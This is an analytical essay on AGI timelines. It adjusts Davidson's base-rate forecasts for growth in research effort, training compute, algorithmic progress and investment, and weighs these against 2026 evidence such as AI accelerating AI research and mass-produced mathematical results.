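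*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gW*)

| Growth in effort per year | Wait if AGI needs 100 years of today's effort | Wait if it needs 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 1,000 years | 900 years |
| 4.3% | 39 | 88 | 49 |
| 11% | 23 | 43 | 20 |
| 30% | 11 | 19 | 8 |

Fast growth in effort shortens the wait and greatly reduces the error from misjudging the difficulty. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs 100 years of work when it needs 1,000 is wrong by 900 years if effort stays flat, but by only eight years if effort grows by 30% a year. At that growth rate, about a quarter of all the work happens in the final year.

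The formula holds only if effort keeps growing until the work is finished. If effort grew by 30% a year for ten years and then leveled off, 1,000 years of work would take 57 years instead of 19. The formula also treats all work as interchangeable, so that ten people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for ten. Research isn't quite like that, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

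### Why Davidson counts in percentages

Nobody knows *W*, so Davidson goes back to trials and failures, but he defines a trial by effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% rise in the computation used for the largest training run so far.

Davidson tried counting each researcher-year as one trial, which might seem more natural, but got strange results. In a field that grows exponentially, recent years contain most of the researcher-years to date, so the forecast concentrates the probability of AGI in one short period. AGI becomes much more likely to arrive after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70, which is oddly precise for a forecast that assumes very little knowledge. And after 1,000 years of growing effort without success, the method would still give the following year as high a chance of success as ever.

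Counting effort in percentage increases avoids both problems. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 has the same chance of success as going from 1 million to 1.01 million. This suits a forecaster who can't tell whether AGI needs a million researcher-years or a billion.

Davidson also derives the percentage rule from a standard economic model of research. In the model, the level of AI technology, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to *L* × *A*<sup>φ</sup>, where *L* is the number of researchers. If φ is positive, past progress makes researchers more productive, and if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. In the twentieth century, the number of researchers kept rising while growth stayed roughly constant, which implies that φ is below 1. In that case, *A* is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, for example, a 1% rise in researcher-years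 always raises *A* by 2.01%.

He then assumes that every 1% rise in *A* is equally likely to produce AGI. The economics doesn't support this assumption, and he bases it on his impression that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each further 1% of progress.

### From 4% to 8%

Davidson needs a first-trial probability for each of these trials, but he has no good data on how many researcher-years past goals took, so he carries over his calendar estimate of 1 in 300. Counting researchers should give the same answer as counting years if AI grew like a typical field, at 4.3% a year, and a higher chance if it grew faster.

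With AI research growing at 11% a year, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field, so the calendar formula can be adjusted by counting each year as about 2.5 trials. The 64 years to the end of 2020 then count as 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40 more trials. This makes the chance of AGI by 2036 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4.2% when each year counts as one trial.

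Multiplying the trials by 2.5 less than doubles the chance, because faster growth also means more failures so far. At a growth rate of 21%, the chance is only 11%. It can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast effort grows, as long as the growth rate has been the same since 1956. Laplace's rule gave the same 20%. A forecaster can get a higher figure only by assuming that effort is growing faster now than it used to, or by starting the count later.

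The extra failures also make the estimate more sensitive to the other inputs than it was with calendar years. Starting in 2000 raises Davidson's central figure to 10%, and using half a virtual success lowers it to 6%. If the typical field grows at 8.6%, about the fastest growth in the individual fields he looked at, instead of 4.3%, the figure is 5.1%.

For the ten years from the end of 2026, the same method gives 5.0%, compared with 2.6% when counting calendar years. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the figures are 8.3% and 5.6%.

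This correction can count the same growth twice. Davidson warns that a forecaster who based a calendar estimate on fast-growing projects has already allowed for the growth. The twelve cases analyzed with the Kaplan–Meier method include the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, where effort grew far faster than 4.3% a year. Applying the full factor of 2.5 to a first-trial probability taken from those cases would therefore overcorrect.

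### Counting computation

Davidson converts between research and computing power using an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what is in a picture. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation. Total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

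His calculation reduces to a short formula if we count in powers of ten:

chance = *m*/(*K* + *n* + *m*)

Here *n* is how many powers of ten the largest training run has already grown without producing AGI, and *m* is how many more it will grow by the target date. *K* is the growth that, judged from the start, would have given even odds of AGI.

- **K is about 27.** The calendar estimate gives even odds after 299 years. In a field growing at 4.3% a year, total research rises by about 5.5 powers of ten in that time, and each is worth five powers of ten of computation.
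- **n was about 17.7 in 2020.** Davidson starts with one dollar's worth of computation in 1956. The price of computation then fell by 11 powers of ten. Spending on the largest run rose from $1 to about $4.6 million, the cost of training GPT-3, which adds 6.7.
- **m was 3.3 or 6.3.** He expected the price to fall by two more powers of ten by 2036. His low case had the largest run costing $100 million by then, and his high case had it costing $100 billion.

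The low case gives 3.3/(27 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 7%, and the high case gives 12%.

His central figure for computation is higher, at 15%, because he averages this approach with three others based on biology. The first gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly what a human brain performs in 30 years. The second gives it a 50% chance by 10<sup>41</sup> operations, an estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The second also ignores any run below 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the amount a brain performs in two weeks, on the grounds that engineers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to fix its faults. The third spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the powers of ten between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup>, and leaves 20% for runs above 10<sup>41</sup>.

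Davidson says he doesn't literally believe the biological hypotheses. They raise the estimate mainly because, under two of them, counting starts so late that it includes hardly any failures.

### How fast the largest runs really grew

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That is a rise of 3.2 powers of ten, so by 2025 training compute had already grown by nearly as much as Davidson's low case allowed by 2036.

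His high case also looks slow so far. It required the largest run to grow about 2.5-fold a year, and his low case required 1.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the growth for leading language models has been about fivefold a year since 2020.

Some unpublished runs may already have passed the low case, which ends at about 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI hasn't said how much computation its record run for Astra used. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the training run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Such guesses can be far off. Nesov had previously expected a leading model of 2027 to use 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>, but lowered that estimate after Anthropic released new information about its models.

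In the updated forecast, *n* is 20.9, and *m* depends on how much the largest run grows by 2036. If it reaches the size in Davidson's high case, *m* is 3.1. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grows at that rate for ten years, *m* is 4.0. If it continues to grow fivefold a year, *m* is 7 and the chance is 13%, but the run of 2036 would then be 10 million times the size of Grok 4's. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a slowdown well before then, with the leading model of 2031 using only about 11 times the pretraining computation of the one in 2028.

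| Approach | Davidson's range, 2021–2036 | Updated, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with research | 7–13% | 6–8% |
| A human lifetime's computation | 9–16% | 7–9% |
| Evolution's computation | 13–22% | 11–13% |
| Even spread over powers of ten | 15–29% | 16–21% |
| Average | 11–20% | 10–13% |

The updated column uses the same formulas with *m* at 3.1 and 4.0. The chances have fallen less than one might expect for a window six years shorter, because the largest run may still grow a thousandfold or more. The human-lifetime approach has lost some credibility, because Grok 4 used 500 times the computation that was supposed to give even odds.

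If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 300, *K* falls from 27 to 9, and the first row of the updated column becomes 9–12%.

As of the end of 2026, giving equal weight to calendar years, researchers and computation produces about a 6% or 7% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's adjustments for past failures and for the possibility that AGI is impossible would lower that estimate.

### Better algorithms

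The largest training run is a poor guide to the best AI if people keep finding ways to train better models with less computation. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by his colleague Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Those models therefore used less than a fifth of the computation behind Grok 4, an older system. (Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.)

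Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual measure of such gains, which is how much less computation a model needs to reach the same capability. If last year's methods needed 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a given result and this year's need 10<sup>25</sup>, algorithms have improved threefold.

Forecasters badly underestimated this number. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, and a more detailed model that Davidson published in 2023. Both expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200% a year, according to Epoch AI's data. Combined with the growth in computation, this made "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on the same ImageNet study that Davidson used for his exchange rate.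 Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like ImageNet, where researchers had already found most of the easy gains.

The error mattered a great deal for the date. Davidson's 2023 model originally put AGI in the early 2040s, and with the corrected growth rates it gives 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) likewise reports that updated inputs move that model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. (Unlike his 2021 report, the model assumes an amount of computation that AGI needs and includes AI's help with research.)

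Estimates of the current rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a far higher figure. One objection is that this estimate draws on models such as Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models can match such a system with much less computation, even if there has been no great advance at the frontier.

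When Davidson counts only computation, faster algorithmic progress perversely makes AGI look further away. His exchange rate is the number of doublings of computation that one doubling of research is worth. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this rate rises from about 5 to about 11, because research looks more valuable compared with computation. *K* then rises to about 60, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 7.6% to 4.7%.

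The obvious remedy is to count effective compute, which includes both computation and algorithmic progress. If the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year from 2027 to 2036 and algorithms improve threefold a year, *m* is 8.8 instead of 4.0. Algorithmic gains from before 2026 also have to be added to *n*. If algorithms improved at the ImageNet rate until 2020 and threefold a year since, those gains add about 18 powers of ten to the 20.9 from computation. With *K* still at 27, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12%. It would be 15% if algorithms improved sixfold a year from 2020 through 2036.

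These figures are rough. Nobody measured algorithmic progress in AI in the 1960s in a comparable way, and it isn't clear that *K* should stay at 27 when the count includes a second source of progress. Doubling *K* lowers the 12% to 9%. Including algorithms probably raises the estimate, but by much less than the growth in effective compute suggests, because the number of failures counted grows too.

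Adding the two kinds of growth also assumes that they are independent, which they aren't. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In training runs of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, it was roughly six times as efficient as the design it replaced, and at 10<sup>17</sup> it was 28 times as efficient. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore depend on training runs getting larger, and would slow if the runs stopped growing.

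Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a way to separate the two. A company would train this year's algorithms with last year's amount of computation, then work out how much computation last year's algorithms would need to match the result. In an invented example, this reduces an apparent threefold gain to 2.5-fold. He thinks the real correction is probably small, because he guesses companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data needed to settle this.

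### Computation outside the largest run

Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation that goes into AI research, but chose the largest training run because it was easier to measure and forecast. The two measures have since diverged. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. But its spending on computation for research was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation once experiments are included.

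Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why a company might hold back from a record-size training run. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000. Committing that many for months would have left too few for experiments and answering customers' questions. By one estimate, answering questions already took 44% of the company's computation.

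Davidson's count leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, which can also make it more capable. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before they answer, so the same trained model can solve harder problems given more time.

The omission matters more now than it did in 2021. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models. Yet Grok 4's training run was still the largest known. If no secret run was larger, Davidson's definition gives no trials for a period when AI improved faster than before.

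## Whether fast-growing investment takes AGI out of the class

Measuring time by effort instead of years keeps AGI in the same class as fusion power and the Moon landing, but years with more effort count for more. A critic could reject the comparison altogether, because AI's money, chips and staff have multiplied for years, and systems that fall short of AGI already earn revenue and do part of the research. If earlier goals had none of these advantages, their record may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

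### AI spending against the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Many of the long-delayed goals had budgets that stalled or shrank, as fusion's did in the United States. The crash programs had plenty of money, but only briefly. Stine shows that funding for the Manhattan Project and Apollo both rose and fell rapidly. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing.

AI spending is still climbing. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would mean average growth of about 42% a year from 2020 to 2026.

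| Spending | In today's dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total | About $36 billion | 0.4% in its peak year |
| Apollo, total | $150–300 billion | 0.4% in its peak year |
| Five technology companies, 2025 | Over $400 billion | 1.4% |
| Five technology companies, 2026 (projected) | Over $800 billion | About 2.5% |

The range for Apollo is wide because people disagree about which costs to include and how to adjust for inflation. Stine's total is about $150 billion in today's money, while TechRadar, citing Reuters, gives $250–300 billion. The 1.4% for 2025 comes from Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026). On any of these figures, the five companies will spend more in 2026 than both government programs cost in total.

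But the table overstates how much of the American economy is going into AGI, because the companies also build abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure within the United States at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Even that figure may include some ordinary office computers, because Epoch AI counts all computer spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend as spending on AI.

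More importantly, many of the chips serve existing customers. Nobody publishes the share used to develop new systems, but about a sixth of the 2026 total would match the 0.4% of GDP that each crash program reached at its peak. OpenAI alone was on track to spend about $9 billion on computation for research in 2025, close to Apollo's average of about $10 billion a year at today's prices, and several other companies are working on similar systems.

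### Revenue before the goal is reached

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Sales can therefore help pay for research, and AI companies depend less than NASA did on a single government's willingness to keep funding them.

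AI companies still depend on investors. Wiblin estimated in July that the industry's data centers would need to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualized revenue of about $200 billion by the end of 2026. Pursuing revenue can also divert work from the original goal, as happened with DNA sequencing.

### AI that helps to build AI

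The best reason to treat AGI differently is that AI contributes to its own development, although this isn't entirely new, since computers helped engineers design better computers.

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computation and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

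- On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.
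- AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. The scores cover tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier work. METR also couldn't publish speedups for the separate stages of training, which would have shown where people still slow progress.

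The size of the speedup surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could interpret their progress as a single jump rather than a faster trend. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

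In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through more computation and better algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If those matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers moving faster also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the increase in labor at roughly tenfold.

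In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of this is due to AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computation for experiments. In his model, algorithmic progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × computation<sup>0.45</sup>. Tripling the rate of progress then takes 7.4 times as much labor if computation stays the same, but only three times as much if computation triples too. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computation is counted separately. If he is right, much of what looks like AI improving itself is the result of ordinary investment, which can run out.

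### Why AGI might still belong

Investment may go to the wrong input, as it did when drug companies paid for more screening. AI companies' spending may likewise be raising scores on well-defined tasks faster than it improves reliability on vague ones. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers still struggle to run real businesses, and considers this gap one of the biggest open questions about when AGI will arrive.

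Some steps, such as the trial runs before a bigger training run, also have to happen in sequence. Kwa, another METR researcher, applies a similar limit to programming. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up or skipped, even instant coding can only double her output.

The most general argument for keeping AGI in the class is that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues divided the rate of progress in various fields by the amount of research behind it. They measured the amount of research as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. The density of computer chips had kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. Across the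 US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so progress per unit of research had fallen 41-fold.

On this evidence, steady progress may require fast-growing inputs, so their growth doesn't by itself make AGI a special case. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic fits this pattern. If ten times the labor makes algorithms improve two or three times as fast, each unit of labor achieves only 20 to 30 percent of what it did before. Some of that drop would come from a shortage of computation for experiments rather than of ideas.

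But Bloom and his colleagues don't show that progress stops. Chip makers kept doubling transistor density for decades because they kept increasing their research effort. So when AGI arrives depends a lot on how long the inputs to AI research can keep growing.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Todd argued in early 2025 that growth in AI's inputs would probably slow between 2028 and 2032. Large companies could afford a training run costing around $10 billion, but the next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that trillions. He expected AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many chips, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. The research workforce would also have to keep doubling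 every one to three years, and the supply of talented people is limited.

He concluded that AI would probably either have transformative effects by about 2030 or improve much more slowly afterwards, and gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. A forecaster who accepts this should not spread the chance of AGI evenly over the coming decades.

The limits on finance have arrived sooner than those on power. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the five companies' capital spending in 2026 will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans. Slok reports that analysts expect the largest data-center companies to spend about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. If they are right, spending will stop multiplying and grow only about as fast as the economy. (The telecommunications boom of the 1990s peaked at 1.2% of GDP before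 it collapsed.)

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US data centers with a capacity of 183 gigawatts will be complete by 2032. Running constantly, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 40% of the electricity the country uses now. That is close to the level Todd thought would require a great many new power plants. Developers also need grid connections and suitable sites, so the estimate could easily be too high.

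Chips are already scarce. Wiblin says the number of machines for printing advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. The cost of computation had been falling by around 30% a year, but the rent for a 2022 Nvidia chip rose by half in the months after December 2025. Manufacturers can switch production from phone chips to AI chips, but after that, further growth will have to come from new machines and better designs.

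None of this had visibly slowed construction by mid-2026. The record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Todd's limits look roughly right, but companies have reached the financial limit and are still expanding, using outside funding.

A slowdown could change the forecast substantially. In Davidson's count of computation, with his first-trial probability of 1 in 300, AGI has about a 0.8% chance of arriving in a year when the largest training run grows 2.5-fold, compared with less than 0.2% in a year when it grows by 20%. The boom therefore makes AGI more likely while it lasts, but if it ends without AGI, the wait could be long.

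### Comparing AGI with goals whose inputs also grew

A middle position is to keep AGI in the class, count effort instead of years, and compare AGI mainly with goals whose inputs also grew quickly. Seven of the twelve cases analyzed with the Kaplan–Meier method arguably qualify: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the human genome, protein structures, computer chess, the cure for cancer and quantum computing.

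With the start dates that best match 1956 for AGI, people reached an estimated 62% of those seven goals within 40 years, compared with 43% for all twelve. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.5% to 9.5%, with one virtual success as before. The Strategic Defense Initiative's budget also grew quickly at first, and if it is added to the group as a permanent failure, the chance is about 9%.

The change is surprisingly small, and it may still exaggerate how much growing inputs help. All five successes are among the seven cases, but governments and companies put more money into goals that already look reachable, and I sorted the cases after their outcomes were known. Applying Davidson's full correction for AI's faster growth to the 9.5% would again count much of the same growth twice.

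For now the middle position seems the most reasonable. Large budgets alone don't justify removing AGI from the class, since the atomic bomb and the Moon landing had large budgets too. AI's contribution to its own research might justify it, but only if that contribution can more than offset the growing difficulty of the work.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be how much AI improves per unit of input, measured over several years. The result depends on which input is used. METR's figures suggest Anthropic is getting more progress from each increase in training computation than it used to, while Cotra's suggest it is getting less from each unit of labor.

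Progress could still accelerate despite falling returns to labor, because better AI also supplies more labor. Suppose one step up in capability makes AI's research labor five times as productive. The next step will arrive sooner than the last one did if it needs three times as much labor, but later if it needs ten times as much. This example leaves out computation for experiments, which could delay the next step in either case.

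Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling already rules out the view that a shortage of computation makes extra labor nearly useless, though he still finds it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

A lab could test this directly by holding a research team's computation fixed, giving the team better AI assistants, and measuring whether its results still come faster. The years from 2027 to 2029 may provide a rougher test if spending levels off as analysts expect. If AI then keeps improving at its recent pace, including at messy work, the case for taking AGI out of the class would be much stronger. If progress slows too, AGI will look more like the earlier goals, and forecasters should expect a longer wait.

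## Testing the base rate and weighing it against direct evidence

Most reference classes for AGI are too small to test. Mathematics is the exception, because it has hundreds of clearly stated problems with dates attached, and in 2026 AI solved a great many of them at once.

### How AI Impacts measured the rate

Davidson's figure of about 1 in 170 for the yearly chance of resolving a conjecture comes from Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 study by AI Impacts. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020 and applied the Kaplan–Meier method. The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of all conjectures are still open after that time. On that curve, the chance of a solution in any one year is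 1 − 2<sup>−1/117</sup>, or about 1 in 169.

The curve also implies that a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one proposed yesterday. If AGI behaved the same way, 70 years of failure wouldn't make it any less likely to arrive next year.

Bergal warns that fame distorts the sample. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, which makes the rate look too high, but hard conjectures also tend to become famous, which makes it look too low. Lists that mathematicians wrote before the problems were solved avoid the first bias. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August survey of whether AI has sped up discovery, counts the solved problems on several of these lists. The table compares those counts with what a half-life of 117 years predicts.

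| List | Problems | Predicted solutions by end of 2025 | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's, 1900 | 19 | 10 | 12 |
| Stephen Smale's, 1998 | 18 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben Green's, solutions since 2019 | 101 | 4 | 13 |

Hilbert's row leaves out nine parts that are too vague or disputed to score, and the lists overlap a little. The rate of 1 in 170 predicted progress on the three famous lists well, so it was a decent guide to famous problems until 2025. Mathematicians solved Green's problems three times as fast as predicted, probably because specialists use his list to choose what to try next.

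### Thirty-two problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted the recent solutions. In six months, AI and the people working with it had helped to resolve 32 of the top 100, including the Riemann hypothesis. That was more than mathematicians had managed from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

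At the old rate, the expected number of solutions in six months is 100 × (1 − 2<sup>−0.5/117</sup>), or about 0.3. The actual number was 32, about a hundred times higher. If the problems had been solved independently at the old rate, the chance of 32 solutions would have been less than 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>, so the old rate clearly no longer applied.

In October OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, and it produced results on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 234 of those results (63%) were full solutions. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to solve that many. Each result took around three hours of the computation behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro account, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total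 was at most about $4 million, excluding the cost of developing the model, which is about what a few dozen mathematicians earn in a year.

Counting effort instead of years would not have predicted this, because neither the number of mathematicians nor the money spent on these problems rose a hundredfold in 2026. The kind of effort had changed, and a base rate holds only while that stays the same.

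The record of solved problems also gave very little warning. As late as August, the survey of discoveries found only three AI-assisted solutions on the well-known lists and called them weak evidence of acceleration. Test scores were a better guide. AI had reached 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, when even fairly bullish forecasters had expected about 32% by the end of 2026.

### Why AGI may not follow mathematics

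Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, while most office work has no such check. A model can therefore practice on thousands of math problems without a person judging each answer.

Easy checking doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though. The same survey looked at seven measures of progress in algorithms, where results are easy to time or score, and found no clear acceleration by August. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year. Yet reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Perhaps people spent far more on using AI to find flaws than to improve algorithms, or perhaps AI is worse at improving algorithms. AI labs may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, which would hide the kind of progress that matters most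 for AGI.

Partial success also counts for more on a list of problems than it does for AGI. Solving only 32 of the top 100 problems was still a historic achievement. If AI learned within six months to do a third of all office jobs, that would be even more startling, but it wouldn't be AGI by Davidson's definition.

The new theorems also have little use in office work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in October, though he expects some practical value to follow once people understand the new ideas (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

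The best argument that the break carries over is that AI now does part of AI research. The atomic bomb, fusion and computer chess all depended on human researchers, so their base rates come from a kind of research that is already changing. Those rates are now more likely to be too low than too high, though it is unclear how much to raise them.

### Who has been too optimistic

Many declared goals took two to four times as long as promised, but Todd's October scoring of recent forecasts suggests that adding a similar delay to AI predictions would often make them worse.

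| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
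| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The task lengths are the time a skilled person would need. Todd had given the last event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

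Company leaders erred the other way, with slippage ratios of one to three. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that many readers considered extreme, did better than most forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. It still underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up well so far. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast that AI revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high.

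The right correction depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. It makes sense to multiply the time until a company's promised date by up to three, but outsiders' forecasts of when AI would reach given test scores needed to be earlier. AGI doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it requires both high ability and dependable performance in real jobs.

The table's six rows are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same few models produced most of the outcomes. Todd attributes his errors mainly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

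### What it takes to reach even odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a base rate with evidence like this. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Counting calendar years gave a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of about 1 to 37, so raising the chance to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37. Starting from 6%, roughly the figure from averaging the estimates based on years, researchers and computation, it takes a ratio of about 16.

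| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 6% | Starting from 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 16% | 24% |
| 10 | 21% | 39% | 51% |
| 30 | 44% | 66% | 76% |
| 100 | 73% | 86% | 91% |

(The 9.5% comes from comparing AGI only with goals whose inputs also grew quickly.)

A ratio of 16 or 37 is hard to judge directly, so it helps to split the future into periods and ask how likely AI as capable as today's would be if AGI arrived in each one. The starting chances below come from Davidson's first-trial probability of 1 in 300, and the likelihoods in the third column are invented.

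| When AGI arrives | Starting chance | Chance of seeing AI like today's | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.6% | 50% | 33% |
| 2037 to 2060 | 5.8% | 30% | 44% |
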